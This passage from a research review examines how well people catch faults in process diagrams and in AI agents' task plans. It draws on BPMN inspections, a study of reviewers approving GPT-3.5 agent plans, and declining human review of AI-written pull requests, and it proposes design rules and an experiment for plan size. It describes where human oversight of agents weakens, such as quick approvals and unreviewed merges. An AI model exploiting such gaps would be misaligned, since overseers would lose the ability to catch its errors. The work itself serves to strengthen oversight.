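After the inspection, Haisjackl and colleagues showed participants the faults they had missed and asked for comments. Some participants did not know the notation, and others had seen a line crossing or a backward arc but did not consider it a problem. Six said they had overlooked something, sometimes because they were busy with another fault nearby.

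One mistake particularly relevant to reviewing plans is to fix a detail and miss the larger fault behind it. The muesli diagram had a task called "muesli received" directly after an event-based gateway, where BPMN allows only events. Three participants wanted to rename it "receive muesli", in the usual verb-object style. But the node should have been an event, so the original wording was right, and changing it would have hidden a clue to the real error.

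The second is to trust a faulty element and doubt the correct ones. One participant did not realize that "check stock market news" was out of place in the product development diagram. She concluded from it that the whole procedure was about stocks, and so criticized the steps that dealt with materials.

Most participants started with an overview and then read the diagram from start to end (seven with the smaller diagram and nine with the larger one). A few skipped the overview. Two instead worked through a mental list, looking for one type of fault at a time, and one of them went through the diagram as many as nine times.

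Reading the diagram again in the same way uncovered few additional faults. Among the participants who began with an overview, five read the smaller diagram a second time and found four more faults in total, three of them found by one person. Two read the larger diagram a second time and found one more. There were still faults to find, as participants who used this approach missed 57 of a possible 98 in the smaller diagram and 77 of a possible 225 in the larger one. Finding nothing on a second reading is therefore poor evidence that a diagram is correct.

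A second reading may be more useful if the reviewer looks for a different kind of fault. Only three people mentioned a line crossing, and the one who found all three crossings had made a separate pass to look for them. The researchers suggest checklists, which have helped in software testing. Only two people used mental lists, too few to show whether that approach works better overall. A checklist for content would also have to be specific to the procedure, since a question like "Can the customer be charged twice?" would help in reviewing a muesli shop's process but not a hospital ward's.

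### Where experts look

An inspection on paper shows the order in which people report faults but not what they look at in between. In *How Do Experts Make Sense of Integrated Process Models?*, Chen, Weber and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 15 experts, all researchers who had also worked as practitioners, as they read a BPMN diagram about car insurance. Depending on the version, the diagram showed business rules, such as who is eligible for a policy, as text notes, as extra connectors and tasks, or behind clickable links. Five experts read each version and answered three questions. The team then replayed each expert's eye movements and asked for an explanation.

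All 15 first scanned the diagram or the question to get their bearings, much as most participants in the inspection study did. For the first question, they read the whole diagram in detail. For the second and third, they relied on memory of where things were and went directly to words that matched the question.

The direction in which the readers followed a diagram depended on what they had to find out. If the answer was in one part of the diagram, they typically started from the result in question and traced the arcs backward to see what led to it. If the question concerned the whole process, they read from start to end. They also set aside parts that did not seem relevant, and before answering they rechecked only the parts they needed.

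These are sensible ways to answer a question, but they can hinder a reviewer. A reviewer who sets aside most of the diagram as irrelevant won't find a fault there, and one who doesn't yet know what is wrong may have no keyword to search for and no task to trace backward from. A reviewer can get a starting point by picking the tasks that would do the most harm if they ran too early, such as a payment, and tracing backward from each. That turns part of the review into a series of local questions, which the experts seemed to handle comfortably. It still won't reveal a missing task unless the reviewer already knows what to expect.

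The participants in this experiment didn't have to find faults, and the diagram had no loops or nested blocks, so the results provide little evidence about the structures that misled readers in earlier experiments. Five readers per version were also too few to show which way of presenting the rules works best.

Readers may look for a sequence even in a diagram that doesn't have one. *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models* (Haisjackl, Zugal and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2012 experiment in which nine academics described four real procedures from declarative diagrams, which show tasks and constraints rather than a path. The diagrams had between 8 and 26 tasks. Readers looked for a task marked as the first and described the rest in the order they supposed the tasks would run. If no task was marked as the first, they looked for one marked as the last or began in the upper left corner. Unconnected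 parts confused some of them, and one complained that an isolated task was only there to confuse people.

An AI agent's task graph can have the same features. Several tasks may have no predecessors, so they can start at once, and separate groups of tasks may have no arcs between them. A reader who reads from the upper left corner across may mistake the layout for an order that the arcs don't require. If two tasks appear in the right order on the page but lack the arc that would enforce that order, this reader could easily approve the graph.

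### Six agent plans and 248 reviewers

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well people review plans written by an AI agent in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and analyzed the results of 248, excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced unusually many poor plans. Each participant did six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model than those in use today. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation.

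The plans were numbered lists with up to three levels, such as 2, 2.1 and 2.1.1. Each top-level step became exactly one action, such as a purchase or a booking, and the lower levels supplied the details. For example, the plan for exchanging currency had 15 lines and the one for booking a television repair had 18.

Three of the plans had flaws. The currency plan put two trades, buying euros and selling dollars, under a single top-level step, so the agent carried out only the first. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with an unnecessary step, which led the agent to request the repair twice.

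About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out, and the other half had to accept them. Within each half, some participants then approved or corrected the agent's actions one by one, while others let it run. The researchers scored each plan from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each range in the table covers the two groups within one half.

| Job | Flaw | Trusted the plan, no editing | Plan quality, no editing → editing | Correct outcome, no editing | Correct outcome, editing |
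|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | two trades in one step | 80–89% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card | missing step | 79–89% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair | unnecessary step | 90–97% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Alarm | none | 94–97% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights | none | 84–87% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip | none | 81% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

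On average, participants who could not edit the plans distrusted 13 percent of the flawed plans and the same share of the correct ones. Being able to edit did not help, since the share of justified judgments was about 50 percent in all four groups. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored the same, because half of the plans were correct.

This measure is a little unfair to the participants. They had to judge whether carrying out the plan could lead to a correct outcome, but He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The credit card plan was missing a step but still led to a correct outcome in more than 70 percent of cases, so people who trusted it were often right. The currency plan is a better test because it never worked unless somebody changed it, and about 84 percent of those who could not edit it trusted it anyway.

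About 14 of the 121 people who could edit the currency plan ended up with both trades completed. This correction rate of about 12 percent is low even for an unfamiliar format, because the researchers had explained in the introduction that each top-level step becomes a single action, and the interface had a button for splitting a step in two. It is also much lower than the rates in the BPMN inspection, but those participants had training in the notation and knew there were faults to find.

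Participants edited the plans often, so a lack of editing doesn't explain the low rate. Of the 121 participants, 104 changed at least one plan, and together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. One split, one addition and one deletion per person, in the right places, would have repaired all three flawed plans. Participants made more than enough edits of each kind in total, but the credit card and repair plans became slightly worse on average. The paper doesn't report edits for each job, so it isn't clear how many were harmless changes to correct plans.

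Editing made every correct plan worse on average. The effect on outcomes was largest, and statistically significant, for the alarm task, which the agent had planned perfectly. Reviewers in the BPMN inspection also reported faults that weren't there, but here such mistakes affected the outcome. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how many plans are flawed. If nearly all of an agent's plans are correct, reviewers who edit freely may do more damage than they prevent. It might be safer to let reviewers mark a suspected flaw and have the agent or a second person respond before anything changes.

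### Checking actions as they happen

Checking the agent's actions one by one worked better for one job, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When participants had to approve each action, the share of correct outcomes rose from about 5 to 23 percent, though most trips still went wrong. For the other jobs, supervising the actions made no significant difference to the outcome.

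Participants who could both edit the plans and supervise the actions had the highest average success rate, at 56 percent, but this was not significantly different from the 54 percent with no involvement. When people were involved, they found the work more demanding and were less confident about the stage they were involved in, although their general trust in the agent did not change significantly. Those with more experience of language models trusted the agent more but were no better at judging its plans.

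One participant in the study by He and colleagues admitted to having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The researchers suspect that this was common because the plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for. A language model can write a tidy plan whether or not the steps will work, so tidiness is a poor sign of correctness. The incentive to look closely was also small, at five pence for each good plan and each correct outcome. People whose own money is at stake may be more careful.

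The researchers suggest showing, beside each step of the plan, the action that the agent expects to take. This could have exposed the flaw in the currency plan. A reviewer would have seen a login and a purchase of euros but no sale of dollars, and could have compared these actions with the request without remembering how the agent turns steps into actions.

### Lists, graphs and the size of a plan

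All the plans in this experiment were lists, so it can't show whether people would find more flaws in a graph. There are reasons to expect they would find more, and reasons to expect fewer. A numbered list puts step 3 after step 2 whether or not step 3 needs anything from step 2. In a task graph, an arc shows when one step depends on another. If the arcs were also labeled with the data they carry, the credit card payment would need an incoming arc with the full card number, and no task in the flawed plan could supply it. A reviewer might notice that gap more easily than a missing line in a list.

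Anyone can read a list from top to bottom without learning a notation, and a reader who does so at least reaches every step. In a graph, the reader has to choose a route and remember which branches are still unread. An experiment could test which format helps people find more flaws by giving two groups the same flawed plans, one as lists and the other as graphs.

Some participants found the plans too detailed, and He and colleagues propose showing further detail only when users ask for it. This would have the same drawback as subprocesses in a diagram. With its lower levels closed, the flawed step in the currency plan would read "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", and users would have only the plural from which to guess that it contained two trades.

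The experiment also doesn't show how many steps a person can review. The researchers chose simple and complex jobs, based on the number of actions and of named items such as cities or card numbers, but the jobs also differed in content and in which flaw, if any, they had. The flaw that people corrected least successfully could have been difficult because of its type rather than the plan's length. None of the plans had branches, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of branching either.

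The point at which reviewers start to miss more flaws in an agent's plan has not been measured. A proper test would plant the same flaw in plans of, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, vary the number of branches separately, and include some correct plans of each size to count false alarms. The experiments described here show that people can miss most instances of a flaw in a plan of only 15 lines, so a short plan does not guarantee a good review.

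### Reviewing twice as much code

Participants in an experiment review only a handful of plans, but in a company that uses AI agents, the work keeps arriving. The best evidence of what happens under a continuing workload comes from code review, in which colleagues check a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before it is accepted into the program, or merged.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a different team (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical director had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written.

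| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests in total (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
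| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person does a fairly fixed amount of careful review, and that extra pull requests mostly get a quick approval or no review. If the 89 percent in the table applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

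A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which makes it less likely that reviewers had become faster without reading less.

The decline is more likely to come from the total workload and the company's decision to let AI tools review and approve some changes than from reviewers treating AI's work more leniently. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, got slightly more comments, and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging.

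These figures come from one company with generous AI budgets and a public target, so they may be more extreme than elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organizations with AI projects and found a smaller gap. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for much of it.

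The analysis also gives separate figures for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, the review rate for their work was about 50 percent, already lower than for other people's. It later fell below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout.

Skipping a review can also be reasonable. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), among open projects that merged some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41 percent of their restructurings and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate was 8 to 14 percent for every type of change. Reviewers seem to have focused their limited attention on the agents' riskier changes.

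*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Reviewers who set priorities by risk would probably spend more time on the requests from developers with little stake and check them more closely.

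### What merge and revert rates can show

At the company with the doubled workload, the usual quality figures changed little when human review dropped. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. Reverts, which undo a change after merging, became slightly less common as a share of all pull requests. These figures alone do not establish that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

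The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it depends on how many faults the reviewers catch. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes have a serious fault. A careful reviewer who stops eight of them merges 92 changes, and a tired one who stops two merges 98, so worse review raises the merge rate. The rate would also reach 98% if the code improved until only two changes had faults and the reviewer stopped both.

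In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests by people and by AI agents. They found that for both groups, the submitter's attributes were the dominant factor in whether a change was merged. A high merge rate may therefore partly reflect reviewers' trust in a familiar colleague.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after review. If reviewers had suddenly let through many changes that broke the product, developers would have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues also found that authors did not follow up AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes within 7 or 14 days. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

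The revert figures are much weaker evidence against damage that takes longer to appear. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change rather than patching it. Code that works today but is hard to maintain, or an unexploited security hole, won't appear in the figures. The share of reverts can also fall because the total number of pull requests grows faster. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

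Plans for AI agents are harder to judge in this way because some actions can't be undone. A developer can revert a faulty change to a program, but an agent can't unsend an email and may not be able to recover a payment. To test its reviewers, a company could use the method from the BPMN inspection and slip a few plans with known flaws into the queue, withdrawing them before an agent acts. The share of these plans that reviewers catch would measure their work directly, and the changes they demand to plans that were already correct would show how much harm they do.

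## Applying the findings to an AI agent's task graph

A company that wants people to review its agents' plans has to decide how to draw the plans and how much to show a reviewer at once. The closest evidence comes from research on process diagrams. How far it applies depends on what task graphs and process diagrams have in common.

### What a plain task graph leaves out

In a plain task graph, every task runs exactly once, and a task with several incoming arcs waits for all the tasks they come from. For any two tasks, either one has to finish before the other starts, or they can run in any order and at the same time. A reader can tell which by looking for a path of arcs from one to the other. In the plan for the bus report, a path leads from "fetch the timetables" to "write the report", so their order is fixed. No path leads from either fetching task to the other, so they can overlap.

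In a plain task graph, no task excludes another and none repeats, so the comprehension experiments' questions about order and concurrency apply, but those about exclusiveness and repetition don't. Figl and Laue's students did worst on the two types that don't apply, though the difference wasn't significant, so a typical question about a plain task graph may be a little easier than one about a process diagram.

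A reader needs to find only one path to show that task B has to wait for task A. Showing that the two tasks are independent is still laborious, because the reader has to rule out every path between them, and this gets harder as the number of arcs grows.

Researchers also use arcs to mean different things. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) defines an agent's workflow as a graph without loops, where an arc means one step needs another's output. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a survey, describes plans as subtasks linked by dependencies. But in AFlow, the survey's main example of automatic workflow design, the nodes are calls to a language model and the arcs represent both logical dependencies and the flow of execution.

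If the arcs in a task graph represent only data, the graph can show every data dependency and still let an agent do tasks in the wrong order. Suppose an agent handles bank loans. To pay out a loan, it needs the amount and an account number, and neither comes from the risk assessment, so the agent could pay before it has assessed the risk. To prevent this, the plan needs an arc that represents only order, or it has to treat the approval as an output that the payment requires.

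Some agents' graphs contain choices and loops. In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the agent can return to earlier subtasks, and each arc has a written condition for following it. The questions about exclusiveness and repetition apply to such graphs, and so do the mistakes readers make when answering them. A task can also contain a choice, such as "book a flight, or a train if the flights are full", which makes the graph look simpler than the plan is.

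### Which guidelines still apply

The Seven Process Modeling Guidelines rely on a notation with events and connectors, so some of them barely apply to a plain task graph.

| Guideline | In a plain task graph |
|---|---|
| 1. Few elements | Applies to tasks and to redundant arcs |
| 2. Few arcs per element | Applies |
| 3. One start, one end | Loses its point |
| 4. Structured | Splits and joins always match in type, but don't always form nested blocks |
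| 5. No OR connectors | Met automatically |
| 6. Verb-object labels | Applies |
| 7. Split above 50 elements | Splitting is still possible, but the number doesn't carry over |

Mendling and colleagues extend guideline 1 to notations, suggesting that a notation may be better for communication if it needs fewer elements to show the same content. A task graph does well by this standard because it has no events or connectors. But a task with five incoming arcs still works like an AND-join, so the reader has to understand that it waits for all five preceding tasks, with fewer symbols to show this.

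An arc is redundant if a longer path already enforces the same order. If the cook mixes before frying and fries before serving, an arc from mixing to serving doesn't change the order. Software can remove such arcs, unless they also show which data a task receives. Merging tasks also makes a graph smaller, but it can hide a fault, as in the currency plan that put two trades into one step.

Guideline 2 sometimes justifies an extra node. Suppose an agent has to complete five checks before it can start any of four launch tasks. Connecting every check to every launch task takes 20 arcs. Adding a milestone called "all checks done" between the two groups reduces this to nine. The average number of arcs at a node falls from 4.4 to 1.8, although the milestone itself has nine, more than any task had before. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers find the version with the milestone easier to understand.

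For guideline 3, several ends can even be useful because they can reveal mistakes. A task with no outgoing arc should produce something the user asked for. If "translate the contract" has no outgoing arc and the user never wanted a translation, either the task is unnecessary or an arc is missing. Joining all such tasks to a common end node would hide the mistake.

Drawing a procedure as a task graph satisfies only part of guideline 4 automatically. In the example from the section on structure, a baker can wash the bowl before the oven is hot. The task graph for this procedure has four tasks and three arcs and can't deadlock, but it doesn't form nested blocks.

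### Fifty elements converted into tasks

To apply the 50-element limit to a task graph, one must decide how many of the 50 elements are tasks, and that number depends on which diagram one uses as a model.

| Diagram | Tasks | All elements | Tasks per 50 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan request | 8 | 27 | 15 |
| Complaint procedure, original | 13 | 37 | 18 |
| Complaint procedure, revised | 15 | 31 | 24 |
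| Bus report, redrawn with connectors | 4 | 8 | 25 |
| Model L | 23–25 | about 31 | 37–40 |

(The lower figures for model L apply if two of its 25 tasks are only start and end markers. The redrawn bus report has a start event, an end event and one pair of AND connectors.)

The limit could thus be 15 tasks or nearly 40. Counting arcs doesn't give a single task limit either. In the study of 2,003 industrial diagrams, the 50 percent mark was at 62 arcs. A task graph has that many arcs at 62 tasks if each task has one dependency, but at 31 tasks if each has two.

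None of these figures is a tested limit for review, because the 50-element rule comes from formal errors that people made while drawing. A plain task graph without loops has no formal errors at any size, because every task can eventually run and the plan always reaches its end if the tasks succeed. Software can reliably find loops before a reviewer sees the plan, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for formal errors. The studies of formal errors didn't count the faults that remain, such as a missing task or dependency.

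A correct graph can still stall while it runs, for reasons that checking it beforehand would not reveal. Anthropic's documentation for running several of its coding agents together, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, warns that agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

### How large agents' plans are

Many plans in current research are very small. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) groups 1,500 examples from two benchmark collections by the number of tool calls in the reference solution. About 66 percent need three or four calls, 5 percent need fewer, and 28 percent need five or more. On the examples with at least five calls, the paper's own planner was off by an average of 0.96 calls in one collection and 0.65 in the other, while an older planner was off by 1.52 and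 1.68. A reviewer would therefore often have to notice an extra or missing call, and a plan with the right number of calls can still include the wrong ones.

The graphs with loops are small too. On a benchmark of financial tasks, *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports averages of three to seven nodes, depending on the configuration. The agents used small, older models and solved only about 10 to 20 percent of the tasks, though the failures could come from the execution as well as the plan. These graphs also take more reading than their node counts suggest. If every subtask can lead to every other, as the title suggests, a graph with seven nodes has 42 arcs. At 8 to 29 words per condition, a reviewer would have to read roughly 350 to 1,200 words on the arcs alone.

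Larger graphs appear where people design the workflow. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) covers 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool in which users connect apps and language models by drawing a graph. The main graphs contain 83,201 nodes and 83,305 arcs, about 14 of each per template. The templates also average six notes and other nodes that do nothing, which suggests that the people who made them thought the graphs needed explaining.

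Only 23 percent of the templates are simple chains. Another 22 percent branch and merge, 19 percent contain loops, and 19 percent consist of several unconnected parts. Tang and colleagues also found that steps requiring a person's approval were relatively uncommon. These figures may not represent companies' own workflows, because people publish templates for others to reuse and may simplify them first.

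On its page about teams of coding agents, Anthropic recommends starting with three to five agents and giving each five or six tasks, which makes 15 to 30 tasks on a shared list. An agent can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, so the list is a task graph, though it isn't drawn as one. The recommended size is meant to keep the agents busy and easy to coordinate, and the page gives no evidence about what a person can check. If an agent writes a separate plan before starting, the software approves it automatically. The user reviews individual edits and commands through permission prompts, but not the plan. The agent team feature is experimental and off by default.

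*Plan-over-Graph* (2025) tested whether language models could schedule tasks in parallel, using artificial task graphs with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 nodes. A connected graph of 50 tasks can have from 49 to 1,225 dependencies. The researchers kept the number low in their largest graphs because long lists of dependencies made the input too long for the models. A person would have trouble reading such a list at a much shorter length than a model would.

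These counts are hard to compare because a node can be one tool call in one graph and a whole software module in another. The level of detail can vary even for the same work. In *LawFlow* (2025), the language model's plans for setting up a business had 10 top-level subtasks, while people's plans had 5. Several of the model's subtasks often corresponded to a single human one. But people broke their subtasks down further, into 8.8 nodes each, so their plans had about 44 nodes. A reviewer who saw only the top level would think the human plans were half the size of the model's.

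### How people read graphs in general

*Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018) surveyed experiments from outside process modeling on how well people read graphs of any kind. Most of the experiments used graphs with tens to a few hundred nodes and few links between them. The survey suggested a threshold of 200 nodes and 10 percent density, subject to confirmation by a controlled study.

Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, ran an experiment of this kind and found that people struggled with much smaller graphs. The 22 participants, who had a background in computer science, saw 42 graphs of 25 to 175 nodes, with two, four or six links per node. They had to count the nodes on the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, and could answer "unsure". The table shows where they began to fail more often than not.

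| Links per node | Right at least half the time, up to | Wrong or unsure more than half the time, from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 nodes (150 links) | 100 nodes (200 links) |
| 4 | 50 nodes (200 links) | 75 nodes (300 links) |
| 6 | 25 nodes (150 links) | 50 nodes (300 links) |

The number of nodes people can cope with halves when the links per node triple. The number of links comes closer to a common limit, somewhere between 150 and 300, but doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because participants coped with 200 links among 50 nodes but not among 100. The exact boundaries are uncertain because there were only two graphs for each combination. *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (2014), an earlier experiment, also found that people were slower and less accurate on larger and denser graphs. Its researchers didn't find the drastic drop they had expected at the highest density, probably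 because they only quadrupled size and density.

Features of the whole graph, such as its size and the number of crossing lines, generally affected difficulty more than features of the path itself. Clutter elsewhere in the graph therefore seems to hinder readers even when it is irrelevant to the question, which is a reason to hide it.

Participants' pupil size and brain activity tended to rise as the graphs became harder and then fall for the hardest ones, probably because they had given up. At six links per node, participants took no longer to answer on large graphs than on small ones. A quick approval alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer found a large plan easy or stopped trying.

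A task graph should be easier to read than these graphs in some ways. Its arcs have a direction, so the reader follows them only one way, and any path between two tasks, not just the shortest, shows that one waits for the other. The layout can also put earlier tasks on the left. In other ways a task graph should be harder to read, because tasks need text labels, which take up space and attention, and participants in the experiment had the two ends of the path highlighted for them. Being right half the time is also too low a standard for a review. The thresholds are therefore best treated as sizes at which a flat drawing has clearly stopped working, and the useful limit is somewhere below them.

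Participants in the experiment couldn't interact with the graph. Software that highlights everything a selected task waits for would do most of the path-finding for the reviewer. Direct dependencies could also be shown in a grid with one row and one column per task. According to Yoghourdjian and colleagues, an earlier study of graphs with up to 100 nodes and 3,600 links found that such grids worked better than drawings for many purposes, though not for following paths.

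### An invented plan with 60 tasks

Suppose an agent has to organize a conference, and its plan has 60 tasks and 110 dependencies. A program divides the plan into six pages of ten tasks, one each for the budget, venue, speakers, schedule, tickets and catering. Each page has 12 dependencies between its own tasks, 72 in total, so the other 38 connect tasks on different pages.

An overview shows the pages as six boxes, joined by seven arcs that stand for the 38 dependencies between pages. The arcs lead from the budget to the venue and the speakers, from both of those to the schedule, from the schedule to the tickets, and from the venue and the tickets to the catering.

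| | Nodes | Arcs | Density | Average number of arcs at a node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 60 | 110 | 0.031 | 3.67 |
| One page | 10 | 12 | 0.133 | 2.4 |
| Overview | 6 | 7 | 0.233 | 2.33 |

Higher density and more arcs per task were both associated with lower scores in the 73-student study, but the two metrics give opposite results here. A page is more than four times as dense as the whole plan, mainly because it is small, while it has about a third fewer arcs per task.

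Density also has several definitions, so a density limit is useless without its formula. *GRADE* (2026) divides the number of arcs in an agent's workflow by the number of node pairs, which gives 0.062 for the whole plan, twice the figure in the table. Yoghourdjian and colleagues divide links by nodes, which gives 1.83.

Arcs per task also makes the pages look better than they are. Each of the 38 dependencies between pages connects two pages, so each page has nearly 13 of them on average. A page that shows only the 12 dependencies within it therefore leaves out slightly more than it shows. The next table lists five faults and whether a reviewer could see them at each level.

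| Fault | Whole plan | Overview | Single page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the catering waits for ticket sales | yes | yes | no |
| The agent prints the badges before it checks the names, both on the tickets page | yes | no | yes |
| The agent sends the caterer the allergy list before ticket buyers have reported their allergies | yes | no | no |
| The venue page and the speakers page both hire a photographer | yes | no | no |
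| No task arranges insurance | only if the reviewer expects one | no | only if the reviewer expects one |

The allergy list is the most worrying case because missing this dependency might make a guest ill. "Send the allergy list" is on the catering page, but it depends on "ask buyers about allergies", which is on the tickets page. Other dependencies also connect the two pages, so the overview has the same arc with or without this one. Each page looks fine by itself, and a reviewer could read all seven drawings carefully without ever seeing the two tasks together.

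The six pages show 72 of the 110 dependencies (65 percent), but they contain only 270 of the 1,770 pairs of tasks (15 percent). A dependency could be missing between any pair, so a reviewer who has checked every page still hasn't checked the other 85 percent of pairs. The share of missing dependencies that are between pages may differ from 85 percent, because most pairs are unrelated.

The overview can also make an arc look stronger than it is. The agent can choose a caterer months before it sells a ticket, but the arc from tickets to catering seems to mean that all the catering waits for all the ticket work. A reviewer who reads it that way might object to a delay that doesn't exist or count on a wait that the plan doesn't enforce.

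Dividing a correct plan into pages can create a loop in the overview. Suppose the venue page had a task "book projectors" that depends on the finished schedule, while the schedule depends on the list of rooms from the venue page. The overview would then have arcs in both directions between venue and schedule, which looks like a deadlock, although the tasks form no loop. Moving "book projectors" to the schedule page would remove the loop from the overview.

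The undivided plan has 60 nodes and 1.83 arcs per node, which puts it between two sizes at which participants in the shortest-path experiment could still find paths more often than not. Every fault in the table is at least visible in this version, provided that 60 labels fit legibly on the screen. It may be sensible to give reviewers both versions and let them switch.

### Provisional design rules

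Each rule below is marked by how well the evidence supports it. "Measured" means that an experiment with readers tested something close to the rule. "Inferred" means that the rule follows from logic or from results for another kind of diagram or task. "Guessed" means that the rule is only plausible.

| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Don't assume that a short plan is easy to check | Measured | About 84 percent of people who couldn't edit a faulty 15-line plan trusted it |
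| Don't rely on a flat drawing of 100 or more tasks with two arcs per task | Measured for shortest paths, inferred for review | Participants failed more than half the time |
| Let software reject loops and list tasks that lead nowhere | Inferred | Neither check requires understanding the tasks |
| Put one action in each task and show that action | Inferred | Reviewers rarely separated two trades in one step |
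| Compare graphs by arcs per task, not by density | Inferred | Density falls as graphs grow |
| Show on each page which tasks elsewhere it depends on, by name | Inferred | Readers did worse when they had to combine separate fragments |
| Let reviewers flag a suspected fault instead of editing the plan | Inferred | Editing made correct plans worse on average |
| Consider dividing a plan at about 30 tasks | Guessed | The conversions give anything from 15 to 40 |
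| Let reviewers select a risky task and see everything it waits for | Guessed | Experts traced backward from a result to answer local questions |
| Replace many-to-many dependencies with a milestone | Guessed | Fewer arcs, but no test with readers |

The total size of a plan may matter less if the reviewer can select a risky task and see only the tasks it depends on. When a payment waits for eight other tasks, the reviewer has nine tasks to look at, whether the plan has 20 or 200. This view helps less near the end of a plan, where a task may wait for nearly everything before it. The software could then show the direct dependencies first and add earlier ones on request. The view also can't show a dependency that is missing from the plan.

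### An experiment to find the limit

To find out how large a task graph people can review, an experimenter could plant faults in graphs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tasks. Each size would have one version with 1.2 dependencies per task and one with 1.8, and each version would appear both as one flat graph and as an overview with pages of ten tasks, making 16 conditions. Keeping the number of dependencies per task constant across sizes is better than keeping density constant, because at the density of the conference plan, a graph of 20 tasks would have only 12 dependencies, too few to connect them all.

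The planted faults must not become harder to find merely because larger plans describe harder work. To prevent this, the experimenter could write a ten-task section, plant a fault in it, and embed the same section in graphs of every size. Some faults should be within a page and others between pages, and each should lie between the same two tasks in the flat version. The faults could include a missing task, a missing dependency and a task that combines two actions. Reviewers would need a written copy of the user's request to notice a missing task.

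Half of the graphs should be correct, and reviewers should know only that some are. The main outcomes would be the share of faults found, the number of false alarms and the time taken. Time should be reported with the share of faults found, because a short time on one of the largest graphs may mean that the reviewer gave up.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find 70 percent of the faults in one condition and 50 percent in another. The experimenter would need about 93 judgments of faulty graphs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each person reviews four faulty and four correct graphs, 16 conditions require about 370 people. Comparing only the sizes, averaged over the other conditions, would take about a quarter as many people, but it couldn't show whether pages begin to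 help at a certain size.

Results for faults within a page should be kept separate from results for faults between pages. Dividing a plan into pages may help reviewers find a fault within a page, such as the badges being printed too early, but stop them from finding one between pages, such as the allergy list being sent too early. Someone who averaged the two results might conclude that dividing the plan makes no difference.

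The experiment may also find no sharp limit. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the faults at 20 tasks, 70 percent at 40 and 60 percent at 60, the acceptable size depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A company might accept 60 tasks for a plan that only drafts documents, but want a second reviewer even at 20 tasks for a plan that pays invoices.
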